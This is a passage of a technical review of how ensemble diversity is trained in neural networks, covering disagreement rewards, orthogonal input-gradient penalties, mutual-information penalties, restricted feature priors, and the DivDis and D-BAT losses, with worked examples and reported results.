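However, when β is at most 1, the loss never favours the move from 0.99 to 0.79 on a training example, because both the member loss and the ensemble loss are lowest when every member is certain of the true class. The harm must therefore come from how training affects predictions on new inputs. Ideally, the reward would separate members only where they were about to make a mistake, but that would require detecting errors in advance.

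Abe and colleagues measured how much ensemble members disagreed on each test image after training with a reward for disagreement, then checked whether an ordinary ensemble classified that image correctly. The ordinary ensemble was right on most of the images where disagreement rose. This was true for both small and large networks, and they found a similar pattern in random forests. The added disagreement is therefore no better targeted in small networks than in large ones, but small networks have fewer good predictions for it to spoil.

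On ImageNet, rewarding disagreement could spoil many predictions that are already confident and correct. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks assigned more than 90% confidence to its prediction on about 55% of the validation images, and about 95% of those predictions were correct.

The argument does not explain why penalising disagreement is harmless, and sometimes helpful, for large networks. Abe and colleagues hypothesise that the penalty reduces variance much as using bigger networks would.

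### Where the argument does not apply

Regression predictions, unlike probabilities, are not capped at 1, so two members that both predict 10 can move to 9 and 11 without changing their average, even if 10 is exactly right. Abe and colleagues therefore predicted that large networks could benefit from a reward for disagreement if they trained with squared error. They tested this by training two large architectures to classify CIFAR images with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and 12 of the 16 ensembles trained with a reward beat the one trained without it. This supports their argument, although image classification is not a typical regression task.

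The same freedom makes collusion easy, because members that predict 110 and −90 also average 10. Regression therefore avoids the problem with confident predictions but is vulnerable to collusion, which may be why Jeffares and colleagues could see it so clearly in their regression tests. A moderate β seems sensible for regression.

Abe and colleagues also tried making classifiers less confident through label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the true class. This reduced the harm from rewarding disagreement, but accuracy still fell as the reward grew.

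Sometimes the right answer is a probability well below 1. If three of five people call a post offensive and two do not, a good prediction might be 0.6, which is the average of two members predicting 0.8 and 0.4. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) uses four datasets of this type: Arabic posts labelled for misogyny, abusive conversations, posts about Brexit labelled for hate speech, and posts labelled for offensiveness. Its loss contains a disagreement term whose sign can be negative, to encourage disagreement, or positive, to suppress it.

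Neither encouraging nor suppressing disagreement was best in every case. On the offensiveness data, encouraging it gave a slightly better match to the annotators' answers in all three versions of the loss. On the abusive conversations, suppressing it was better in two of the three. The largest effects were on the Brexit posts, where the majority class outnumbers the minority about ten to one. Suppressing disagreement there cut the cross-entropy from 0.66 to 0.37 in one version and from 0.46 to 0.35 in another. In the third, encouraging disagreement was better, at 0.35 against 0.45.

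Cui and colleagues think that the best sign for the disagreement term depends on why the annotators disagree. In their view, the ensemble should preserve variation that arises because people read a post differently, but reduce variation that comes from rare classes or patchy labelling. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because on the Brexit posts the better sign changed with the version of the loss even though the annotators stayed the same. Unlike in the other experiments, Cui and colleagues froze the members beforehand and learned only how many to use and how much weight to give each, so the disagreement term could not make any member worse.

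### Better members or more varied ones

All the rewards described so far increase disagreement but make the individual members somewhat less accurate. Combining different architectures that perform about equally well can produce disagreement without this loss. Abe and colleagues built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four networks of similar performance, and compared them with ensembles of a single architecture.

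When their members were equally good, mixed ensembles were generally slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the best individual networks, whose predictions were nearly identical. Given a pool of trained networks, choosing the strongest would therefore work better than choosing the most varied.

Decision trees behave in the opposite way. The best random forest in the study was also the most diverse. To find where the behaviour changes, Abe and colleagues used a simple classifier whose size they could vary smoothly. Larger members always made a better ensemble. Until the members were roughly large enough to fit their training data perfectly, the improvement came from more diversity. Beyond that size, diversity fell and the improvement came from better members.

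In their survey of earlier methods, no method that rewarded diversity using only the training set had a reported accuracy gain of two points or more over an ordinary deep ensemble. The few larger gains came from methods that used additional data, such as those that make members disagree on unlabelled inputs.

### Language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, ran a similar test on models that predict text one byte at a time. They trained a model for a little over 60% of its planned run, then copied it. The original continued training as normal, while the copy trained on the same remaining text in a different order, with a full-strength reward for disagreeing with the original. For comparison, they trained another copy without the reward.

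The reward made the diversity gap 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but it also raised the average member loss by almost the same amount as it raised the gap. The figures below are in thousandths of a bit per byte and apply when the ensemble averages scores.

| Parameters | Rise in diversity gap | Rise in member loss | Share of the gain lost | Change in ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 12.9 | 12.2 | 94% | −0.7 |
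| 6.5 million | 11.3 | 10.5 | 93% | −0.8 |
| 21.4 million | 9.3 | 9.8 | 106% | +0.6 |
| 50.7 million | 8.3 | 7.8 | 95% | −0.4 |

With averaged probabilities, the ensemble got worse at all four sizes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the penalty "pointless".

Training two models separately from the start worked far better than rewarding disagreement. For the smallest model, separate training gave a diversity gap of 30 thousandths of a bit, compared with 7 for the ordinary late copy and 20 for the copy with the reward. The separately trained models were individually just as good as the ordinary late copies, and their ensemble's loss was 23 thousandths of a bit lower than that of the late-copy pair. The reward improved the loss by about 1 thousandth of a bit at most, whatever its strength.

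These models are tiny, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made only one run per size. Repeating the ordinary training changed the original model's loss by up to 0.26 thousandths of a bit, so the net changes in the table's last column deserve little weight. The changes that nearly cancel are much larger than that noise. Predicting the next byte of text involves a lot of real uncertainty, so confident, correct predictions may not be the only reason rewards for disagreement fail.

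The paper is mainly about how ensembles behave as language models grow. The diversity gap between separately trained models shrinks with size, as Abe and colleagues saw in image networks. But the rest of the avoidable loss (loss that a perfect predictor would not have) shrinks faster. Averaging therefore removes a growing share of the avoidable loss, and at some size two models should beat one model with the same total number of parameters.

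That size is very uncertain. For one family of models trained on a fixed amount of data, the estimates run from about 3 trillion to over 1,000 trillion parameters per member. For another family, with training compute held equal, they run from 20 billion to 750 billion. If the trend holds, it weakens the case for always preferring a larger single model, but it does not support rewarding disagreement, because the gains come from training the members separately.

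### Ensembles that share most of their weights

Training members separately takes a lot of compute, so many people use ensembles whose members share nearly everything. Members of these ensembles may hardly differ at all, which is the opposite of the problem in a colluding ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the longer two models train as one before splitting, the less they disagree afterwards. By their fitted formula, a pair that splits halfway through training loses about 63% of the diversity gap that separate models would have. Pairs that shared a frozen model from late in training and trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) kept less than half the gap of late-splitting pairs that trained all their weights.

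BatchEnsemble, a popular and efficient method, shares more between members. In each layer, all members use the same weight matrix, and each member rescales its rows and columns with its own short lists of numbers. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four members need about 266,000 numbers in total, compared with over a million for four separate networks.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that BatchEnsemble is more or less a single model. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a single network was 94.1% accurate, BatchEnsemble 93.8% and a deep ensemble 95.2%. The members' disagreement, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the deep ensemble. On heavily corrupted images, it rose to 0.176 for the deep ensemble but only 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. In a simpler network trained on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's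 members had almost identical weights and predictions.

The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results, but with wider and deeper networks and several times as much training. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect much of that gain came from the larger networks. They didn't reward diversity, so their result shows how such closely tied members behave when training doesn't encourage them to differ.

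*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) added such a push to another kind of shared network. Each member has its own head and its own set of scaling factors, one for each feature in the backbone's normalisation layers. A factor near 0 nearly switches the feature off for that member, and a factor near 1 leaves it on. An extra loss term compares the members' factors for each feature, and a temperature setting controls how unequal they should be. A very low temperature pushes each feature towards being used by only one member, while at a very high temperature the term has no effect and members can share every feature.

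Şuteu and Şerban varied the temperature for a large network on CIFAR-100, with three runs at each setting, and found that a moderate level of sharing worked better than either extreme. They judged the results by accuracy together with calibration, which is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across the range of temperatures, members with less similar scaling factors also had a larger diversity gap, with a correlation of about 0.85. Şuteu and Şerban's ensembles matched or beat deep ensembles while using a fraction of the parameters.

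This does not contradict the finding that rewarding disagreement hurts large networks. Abe and colleagues studied members that already differed because they had separate weights, and rewarded differences in the members' answers. Şuteu and Şerban started with members that had little to make them differ, and their loss term depends only on which features each member uses, not on the answers.

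## How can members be made to use different features while giving the same answers?

Members that all predict "cow" for the same photograph can still be sensitive to different parts of it. A training loss can therefore reward them for using different features without pushing any of them towards a wrong or less confident answer, the problem that made rewards for disagreement harmful in large networks. Most of these losses compare the members' input gradients, and some compare the networks' internal features. Another option is to build the members so that they cannot all use the same features, which requires no extra loss.

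These methods have found features that ordinary training missed, but they do not identify which feature is intended. The best results also required unlabelled images in which the features predict different labels.

### Input gradients

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. The first, a, is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The second, b, is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the source data every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, so a and b are always equal. A classifier turns the two numbers into a score, and a positive score means "cow".

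The input gradient lists how fast the score changes as each input increases. For the score w₁a + w₂b, it is (w₁, w₂).

| Classifier | Score | Input gradient | Cow on grass | Cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | a | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Background | b | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| Mixed | (a + b)/2 | (½, ½) | +1 | 0 |

All three classifiers give identical scores on the source data, but their gradients differ. Two gradients can be compared using their dot product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles (orthogonal). For the animal and background classifiers, the dot product is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, because neither reacts to the feature that the other uses. For the animal and mixed classifiers, it is ½, because both react to the animal.

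Gradients on the source data also indicate how scores will change on new inputs. Replacing the grass behind a cow with sand changes (a, b) from (1, 1) to (1, −1), a step of (0, −2). The dot product of this step with the gradient gives the change in score, which is 0 for the animal classifier and −2 for the background classifier. For a neural network, the dot product only approximates the change, and the approximation gets worse further from the source data.

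Orthogonal gradients do not guarantee that each member uses a single feature. For example, the scores (3a + b)/4 and (3b − a)/2 also have orthogonal gradients and fit every source label. The first depends mostly on the animal. The second depends mostly on the background, and in it a cow counts as evidence for "camel".

### Locally independent members

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, turned this idea into a loss. They call two classifiers locally independent if the small change to an input that most increases one score leaves the other score unchanged. Write ∇f for the input gradient of classifier f. A small step of size ε along ∇g changes the score of f by about ε times the dot product of ∇f and ∇g, so orthogonal gradients make the classifiers locally independent. The loss is

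loss = sum of the members' prediction losses + λ × sum over pairs of the average of cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is their dot product divided by both their lengths. It is 0 for orthogonal gradients, 1 for parallel ones and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the lengths prevents a member from lowering the penalty just by becoming less sensitive to everything. Squaring the cosine penalizes opposite gradients as much as parallel ones. The cosine is also the correlation between the changes in the two scores when one adds slight Gaussian noise to an input.

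Ross and colleagues wanted to make an ensemble's averaged predictions more accurate, especially on unfamiliar inputs. They tested ensembles on five tabular datasets, first with a random test set. For a harder test, they trained on the half of the examples closest to the centre of the data and tested on the rest. The figures below are AUC, the chance that the ensemble ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

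| Dataset | Random test set, independent | Random, gradient penalty | Distant test set, independent | Distant, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The penalty helped substantially on two of the five distant test sets and made little difference elsewhere. Negative correlation learning reached 0.94 and 0.90 on those two.

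Ross and colleagues also predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. With about a million patient visits in the dataset, every method had an AUC of about 0.75, and tuning selected the weakest gradient penalty tested. With only 1,000 training examples, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711, while negative correlation learning reached 0.697. The penalty probably helped more with less data because more hypotheses fit a small dataset, so members can differ more without losing accuracy.

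The individual members were also informative. High blood levels of urea nitrogen and creatinine both indicate kidney failure, but ordinary networks associated high creatinine with a somewhat lower risk of death, which confused the clinicians who looked at them. The two measurements overlap so much that an ordinary network can use one and learn the wrong sign for the other. Of two networks trained with the penalty, one associated high creatinine with a higher risk, as the clinicians expected.

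Training with this method took about 1.5 times as long as independent training, because the penalty requires second derivatives. The result depends on the scale of each input, so the inputs should be standardised first. Data with D input dimensions can support at most D fully independent members, and often far fewer if they must all be accurate.

### Four-tile collages

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, used a similar penalty for the other aim, finding hypotheses that ordinary training misses. Their loss adds up the plain dot products of the members' gradients:

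loss = sum of the members' prediction losses + λ × sum over pairs and examples of ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

Each member's gradient is the gradient of its highest class score. Unlike the squared cosine, the dot product can be negative, so this loss favours opposite gradients over orthogonal ones. Members can also reduce a positive dot product by shortening their gradients. Teney and colleagues also tried cosines, which worked no better, and squaring the gradients before comparing them, which did not work at all.

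They tested the loss on collages of four small greyscale images: a handwritten digit (0 or 1), a house number (0 or 1), an item of clothing (pullover or coat) and a vehicle (car or truck). All four tiles matched the label in each of the 51,200 training collages. In each of the four test sets, a different tile still matched the label and the other three were random, so a network's accuracy on the four sets shows which tiles it uses.

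The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16 units. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test set.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this tile informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 networks, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 networks, gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 networks, gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
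| 96 networks, gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Without the penalty, all 32 networks used the digit and did no better than chance on the other tiles. With the penalty, for each of the other tiles, every run of 32 included some networks that used it. The networks specialised, so one that was good at house numbers was close to chance on digits. Most networks still relied on the digit or the clothing, which is partly why a larger collection of networks helped.

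Oracle selection means choosing the best network by its test labels, which a real user would not have. The figures therefore show that the collection contained a good network, but not that a user could have found it. Chance alone does not explain them, because each test set had 10,240 collages, and the best of 96 networks that guessed at random would typically score only a little over 51%.

Collages are an unusually easy test for gradient penalties because their features occupy separate pixels, whereas an object's colour and texture share the same pixels in a photograph.

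Teney and colleagues trained all the networks at the same time. When they trained them one after another, each new network tended to use a different pixel of the same digit and never moved to another tile. Morwani and colleagues, however, got more robust ensembles by training in sequence. They define simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input, and a method that excludes everything in that projection would prevent the next network from switching to a neighbouring pixel.

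More collages of the same kind would probably not have helped ordinary training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as minimizing the length of a description of the hypothesis plus the length of a description of the labels given that hypothesis. Their theory predicts that, with more data, a network switches from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once the switch shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the hypothesis. They found the predicted sequence of switches in networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark. But in the collages the digit already predicts every label, so a more complex feature would not shorten the description of the labels, however many examples there are.

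### From collages to photographs

For photographs, Teney and colleagues applied the penalty to small heads on a frozen backbone and compared gradients with respect to the backbone's features instead of the pixels. One dataset, Biased Activity Recognition, shows six activities, each in one kind of place during training and another at test time. For example, climbers are on rock in the training photographs and on ice in the test photographs.

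With 64 heads, the penalty raised the best head's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1% and the accuracy of the average prediction from 63.1% to 66.1%. Two simpler penalties, one discouraging large gradients and the other large scores, each raised the best head's accuracy to 67.0%, although neither compares the heads with each other. Most of the improvement in the best head may therefore come from ordinary regularisation. Teney and colleagues tuned the strength of every penalty on the test set, so all these figures are optimistic.

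The other dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The heads were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The penalty raised the best head's accuracy, averaged over the four styles, from 82.9% to 84.2%. To check that this was not just a lucky choice, Teney and colleagues took the head that did best on the paintings and used it to detect horses and people in a different dataset. Its AUC was 79.7, against 74.6 for the best head trained without the penalty. The simpler penalties reached at most 76.3. This comparison is the clearest evidence on natural images that making the heads differ helps.

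*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) describes an alternative that needs only one network. The method finds predictive features that are already available in the early layers and suppresses them, so that later layers have to learn more complex ones. This avoids having to choose among ensemble members, but it assumes that the easy feature is the wrong one. The paper notes that a simple feature is sometimes the best one available.

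### Gradients can differ in ways that do not matter

Two classifiers can have orthogonal gradients and still make the same prediction on every real photograph. Suppose we describe each photograph with a third number, c, which measures a pattern of isolated bright pixels that never occurs in real photographs, so c is always 0 for them. The scores b + c and b − c have gradients (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), whose dot product is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The gradient penalty therefore treats the two classifiers as completely different, even though both scores equal b on real photographs, which makes both the background classifier.

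Images give classifiers many ways to do this, because most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise and natural images fill only a small part of the space, called the data manifold. Ross and colleagues had pointed out the problem and suggested comparing only the parts of the gradients that lie along the manifold. In the example, this leaves (0, 1, 0) for both classifiers, so the comparison shows that they are identical.

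The follow-up by Teney and colleagues, *Predicting is not Understanding*, made this work on the collages. Projecting the gradients strictly onto the manifold had failed in their early experiments, because the loss was too hard to optimise. They used a second penalty instead:

manifold penalty = squared distance between a member's gradient and its projection onto the manifold

This discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in real images. They learned the manifold from unlabelled images, using either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, or an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

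The next table gives the best accuracy on each collage test set, averaged over the four sets. The selection is again by test labels.

| Training | Networks | Average best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8 | 62.5% |
| Squared cosine | 8 | 63.0% |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Dot product | 8 | 64.2% |
| Dot product | 128 | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and manifold penalty | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
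| Trained on data where one tile is informative | – | 85.5% |

Many networks became sensitive to just one or a few pixels when trained with the squared cosine alone. Adding the manifold penalty made their gradients cover whole tiles, even though nothing in the networks' design favoured neighbouring pixels. Four networks were enough to cover the four tiles. The method stopped working well beyond about 24 networks, which matches an estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent directions.

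The improvement over the earlier method is hard to measure exactly. For eight networks with the dot-product penalty, the 2021 paper reported an average of 73.7%, while the follow-up reports 64.2%. Much of the final accuracy also comes from fine-tuning, which drops both penalties and trains each network further on only the pixels to which it is more sensitive than any other member.

The manifold penalty needs unlabelled data as well as labelled data. For the collages, Teney and colleagues learned the manifold from the training and test images together, without labels. The test images include every combination of tiles, including the mismatches missing from the training set. In the two-number example, a manifold learned only from the source data would be the single direction in which a and b change together. The projected gradients of the animal and background classifiers would then be identical,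 so the penalty would not distinguish these two useful hypotheses. The problem is less extreme with real source images, which vary in many other ways, but Teney and colleagues still recommend using unlabelled data of the kind expected at test time.

They also tested the method on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the task is to detect tumours in slides from new hospitals. They trained 12 linear classifiers on the frozen features of an existing network. A linear classifier's gradient is just its weights, and here the strict projection did work. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 68.4%. The best classifier reached 74.6% with orthogonal gradients alone and 81.6% with gradients restricted to the manifold. The frozen network had therefore learned useful features that its original classifier did not use. However, the best classifier for one new hospital was typically not the best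 for another, so labels from one hospital could not be relied on to choose the classifier for another.

On yes-or-no questions about photographs, the restriction mattered more than how much the models differed. Three models trained without either penalty got at most 66.5% right on questions with unusual answers. Orthogonal gradients alone gave 67.1%, and adding the restriction gave 72.5%. With or without the restriction, the models differed by a similar amount in which parts of the image they used, so the restriction seems to have led them to more useful features, not just more varied ones.

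### Duplicate features in a shared backbone

Both papers by Teney and colleagues used frozen backbones for photographs. The follow-up warns against training a shared backbone with the gradient penalty, because the backbone could copy one feature, such as the background, into a different channel for each head. The heads' gradients would then be orthogonal even though every head still relied on the background.

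Freezing the backbone prevents it from making new copies of a feature, but it may already contain several. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that ordinary training replicates simple features many times, and that this is why the final layer relies on them so heavily. If so, orthogonal heads could each use a different copy of the same feature.

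A frozen backbone may also represent the intended feature very weakly. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes networks trained on digits stacked on small photographs. A classifier trained on their last-layer features could use the photographs only by applying weights about 50 times as large as usual. Common regularisers penalise large weights, so a head might not find that feature even when it is penalised for copying the other heads.

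### Penalising shared information

One can also compare the members' features instead of their gradients. In *DICE*, Rame and Cord (2021) want members "to predict the same thing, but for different reasons". They measure overlap by mutual information, which is how much one member's features reveal about another's. Unlike a distance between feature vectors, mutual information does not change if one member stores the same features in a different order.

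Driving the mutual information to zero would be a mistake. If two members always distinguish two equally common classes, their features must share at least one bit, which is the label itself. Rame and Cord therefore penalise only the information that the features share beyond the label, called conditional mutual information. For two members with features Z₁ and Z₂, images X and labels Y, the loss is

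loss = sum over members of [I(X; Zᵢ | Y)/β − I(Y; Zᵢ)] + δ × I(Z₁; Z₂ | Y)

The first term in the brackets discourages each member from storing image details irrelevant to the label, and the second rewards it for storing the label. The last term is the diversity penalty.

This penalty is hard to calculate directly, so Rame and Cord estimate it with another network, the discriminator. It receives a class and a pair of feature vectors, one from each member, and learns to tell whether both came from the same image or from two different images of that class. If both members encode the fence next to a particular cow, their features match more closely when they come from the same photograph, and the discriminator can use that match. The members are trained so that the discriminator can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, which pushes at least one member to stop encoding the fence.

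DICE improved accuracy consistently but only slightly. On CIFAR-100, four ResNet-32 members that shared their early layers went from 76.8% with independent training to 77.5% with DICE. Four fully separate networks went from 77.4% to 77.9%, and five networks trained with DICE matched seven trained independently. Part of the gain came from discouraging irrelevant details. In an ablation with the four partly shared members, this raised accuracy from 76.7% with independent training to 77.0%, and adding the diversity penalty raised it to 77.5%. A penalty on all shared information, including information about the label, reached 77.3%. Making the diversity penalty too strong hurt the individual members, as overly strong rewards for disagreement also do.

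These experiments measured accuracy, confidence and the detection of unfamiliar images, but not reliance on spurious features. DICE may not help much when a spurious correlation is complete. In the two-number example, b is +1 in every photograph labelled "cow". Two members that both use only b share no information beyond the label, so the penalty is already zero and does not push either of them to use the animal instead. In real photographs, the penalty can act on details that vary among cow photographs, such as the length of the grass, but not on the presence of grass, which is the same in all of them. Input gradients avoid this problem because they depend on how a member's output would change if the grass changed.

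### Building the difference in

Researchers who already suspect which features might mislead can stop some members from using them. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained some networks on images reduced to their edges, which removes most colour and texture. Other networks used BagNet, an architecture that looks only at small patches and so cannot use an object's overall shape. The training had no diversity term.

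The resulting networks made quite different mistakes. On the STL-10 photographs, with 100 labelled examples per class, the correlation between two networks' correctness on the test images was 0.55 for two ordinary networks and 0.21 for an edge network and a BagNet. The average of two ordinary networks was 57.1% accurate, and the average of the edge network and the BagNet was 61.4% accurate.

This advantage mostly disappeared with more labels. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, two ordinary networks together reached 92.8%, and the best mixed pair reached 93.0%. On ImageNet, two ordinary networks beat the best mixed pair, 63.4% to 62.9%, because the restricted networks were individually much weaker. Similarly, Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty helped on the hospital data with 1,000 examples but not with the full dataset.

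Built-in differences were far more useful against spurious features. Jain and colleagues tinted each labelled STL-10 image a colour that depended on its class, then tested the networks on images without that link. An ordinary network was 14.0% accurate, a BagNet 13.1% and an edge network 56.0%. In a second test, the networks classified faces as male or female, and the labelled photographs showed only blond women and non-blond men. The ordinary network was 67.1% accurate and the edge network 80.9%.

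The edge network did well because the misleading feature was a colour, which edge detection removes, but it would have kept a misleading shape. Choosing a restriction therefore means guessing which kind of feature is misleading, since the labels don't show this. Gradient penalties don't require that guess, but the user must still choose among the resulting models. Averaging the networks' predictions instead of choosing one network gave worse results here. After the edge network and the BagNet were trained further on their own predicted labels for unlabelled images, the edge network reached 57.3% on the tinted task, while the average of the two reached only 48.3%.

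Jain and colleagues got much better results by co-training the two networks. Each network labels the unlabelled images it is most confident about, and both then train on the combined labels. When tint and class were not linked in the unlabelled images, the BagNet's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 55.3%. On the faces, the BagNet's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 91.4%, and the edge network's rose from 80.9% to 89.6%.

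Most of this gain came from the unlabelled images. When Jain and colleagues used unlabelled faces with the same complete link between hair colour and sex, the BagNet reached only 76.5%. It still improved because the edge network's mistakes did not follow hair colour. But a new ordinary network trained on the pair's combined labels reached 78.5%, slightly less than the edge network had reached before it was given any unlabelled images.

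## How do losses on unlabelled data make heads disagree?

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE train every head or network on the source labels in the ordinary way, and also train them to disagree on unlabelled target images, such as a photograph of a cow on sand. DivDis trains heads to make statistically independent predictions on these images, D-BAT trains networks to make opposite predictions, and ACE trains heads to disagree confidently on a limited number of the images.

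The methods differ mainly in how they treat target images on which the features agree, so each suits a different kind of target data.

### Four target images

Suppose the target data are four photographs, one for each combination of animal and background. Two are disputed, meaning the animal and background imply different labels, so the mix rate is 0.5. The table gives the probability that each of three heads assigns to "cow", with each head having a confidence of 0.9.

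| Target image | Background head | Animal head | Opposite of the background head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cow on sand (disputed) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Camel on grass (disputed) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training tends to produce the background head. A useful loss should then favour pairing it with the animal head rather than with a copy of itself or its exact opposite.

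### DivDis: independent predictions

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions on target images. For two heads this is

MI = sum over label pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target images on which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b. Similarly, p(a) is the share on which the first head predicts a, and p(b) is the share on which the second predicts b. If the predictions are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

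Suppose each head predicts its more probable label. The background head and its copy both predict "cow" on half of the images and "camel" on the other half. Each of these two combinations contributes ½ × ln(½ ÷ ¼), so the heads' mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69. The background and animal heads produce all four combinations equally often, so their mutual information is 0. The background head and its opposite never agree, but each prediction determines the other, so their mutual information is also 0.69. Minimising mutual information therefore favours the animal head over both the copy and the opposite.

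A head that predicts "cow" for every target image also has zero mutual information with any other head, because a constant prediction reveals nothing. Lee and colleagues add an optional term to discourage this. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the head's average prediction on the target images to an assumed label distribution, which can be the source distribution if the two are likely to be similar. If the assumed distribution is half cows and half camels, a head that always predicts "cow" has a penalty of 0.69 and the animal head has none. The full loss is

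loss = sum over heads of source cross-entropy + λ₁ × sum over pairs of MI + λ₂ × sum over heads of the one-label penalty

Each training step updates the shared backbone and all the heads together. Lee and colleagues mostly set λ₁ to 10, but used 1,000 for a language task.

Their code computes mutual information from the heads' probabilities instead of their final labels. In the example, this gives 0.22 for the copy, 0 for the animal head and 0.22 for the opposite. The order is the same, but the heads can now also reduce the loss by becoming less confident. If the background head and its copy both lower their confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, their mutual information drops from 0.22 to less than 0.001, even though they still use the same feature. The one-label penalty does not prevent this, because an unsure head can still predict each label equally often on average. Daniels and colleagues criticise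 DivDis for having no term that discourages indecision.

### DivDis with two heads and with twenty

Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with points in a square. The source data fill only two quadrants, with one class at the upper left and the other at the lower right. A vertical line through the centre separates the classes, and so does a horizontal line or any line through the centre that slopes up to the right. The target data fill all four quadrants, and the true boundary is the vertical line.

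With two heads, DivDis first learned two similar boundaries. Until about the hundredth training step, the source loss fell while the mutual information rose. Then both fell, and the boundaries moved apart until one head used the horizontal coordinate and the other used the vertical one. DivDis still found both boundaries when Lee and colleagues added noise that made the true one harder to learn.

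They also trained 20 linear heads on the same task. Their boundaries covered the whole range of lines that fit the source data, including the diagonal that ordinary training finds. Only the vertical and horizontal boundaries give fully independent predictions, since they disagree on half of the square. Any other line that fits the labels lies between those two, so in a problem with two features, the extra heads are blends of both.

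Training models independently produces much less variety than DivDis. In a version with three coordinates, Lee and colleagues measured how strongly each head's predictions correlated with each coordinate. Separately trained models used all three roughly equally, while the DivDis heads came much closer to using one coordinate each.

### D-BAT: opposite predictions

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, independently proposed D-BAT, or Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. They start from a worst-case argument. Suppose an ordinary network has learned the background, and assume that the true labelling also fits the source data. The network's error on the target data then cannot exceed its largest possible disagreement with any hypothesis that fits the source data:

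target error of h₁ ≤ maximum, over hypotheses h₂ that fit the source data, of the disagreement between h₁ and h₂ on the target data

In the four-image example, the animal head is the h₂ that reaches this maximum. Any hypothesis that fits the source labels must classify the cow on grass and the camel on sand correctly, assuming that they resemble the source images. It can therefore disagree with the background head only on the two disputed images, and the animal head disagrees on both.

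It is hard to train a network under a strict requirement to fit the source data, so Pagliardini and colleagues use a weighted sum instead. For each target image, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "cow" from the first and second networks. The loss for the second network is

loss = source cross-entropy + α × average over target images of −ln[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different labels if each sampled its label from its predicted probabilities. When both are 90% sure of the same label, this probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. When they are 90% sure of different labels, it is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The copy agrees with the background head on every image, so its average loss is 1.71. The animal head agrees on two images and disagrees on two, so its average is 0.96. The opposite head disagrees on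 all four and has the lowest average, 0.20.

The source labels have to counteract this preference for the opposite head. If the photograph of a cow on grass resembles the source images, a network that calls it a camel will have a high source cross-entropy. α determines whether that cross-entropy is high enough to outweigh the preference.

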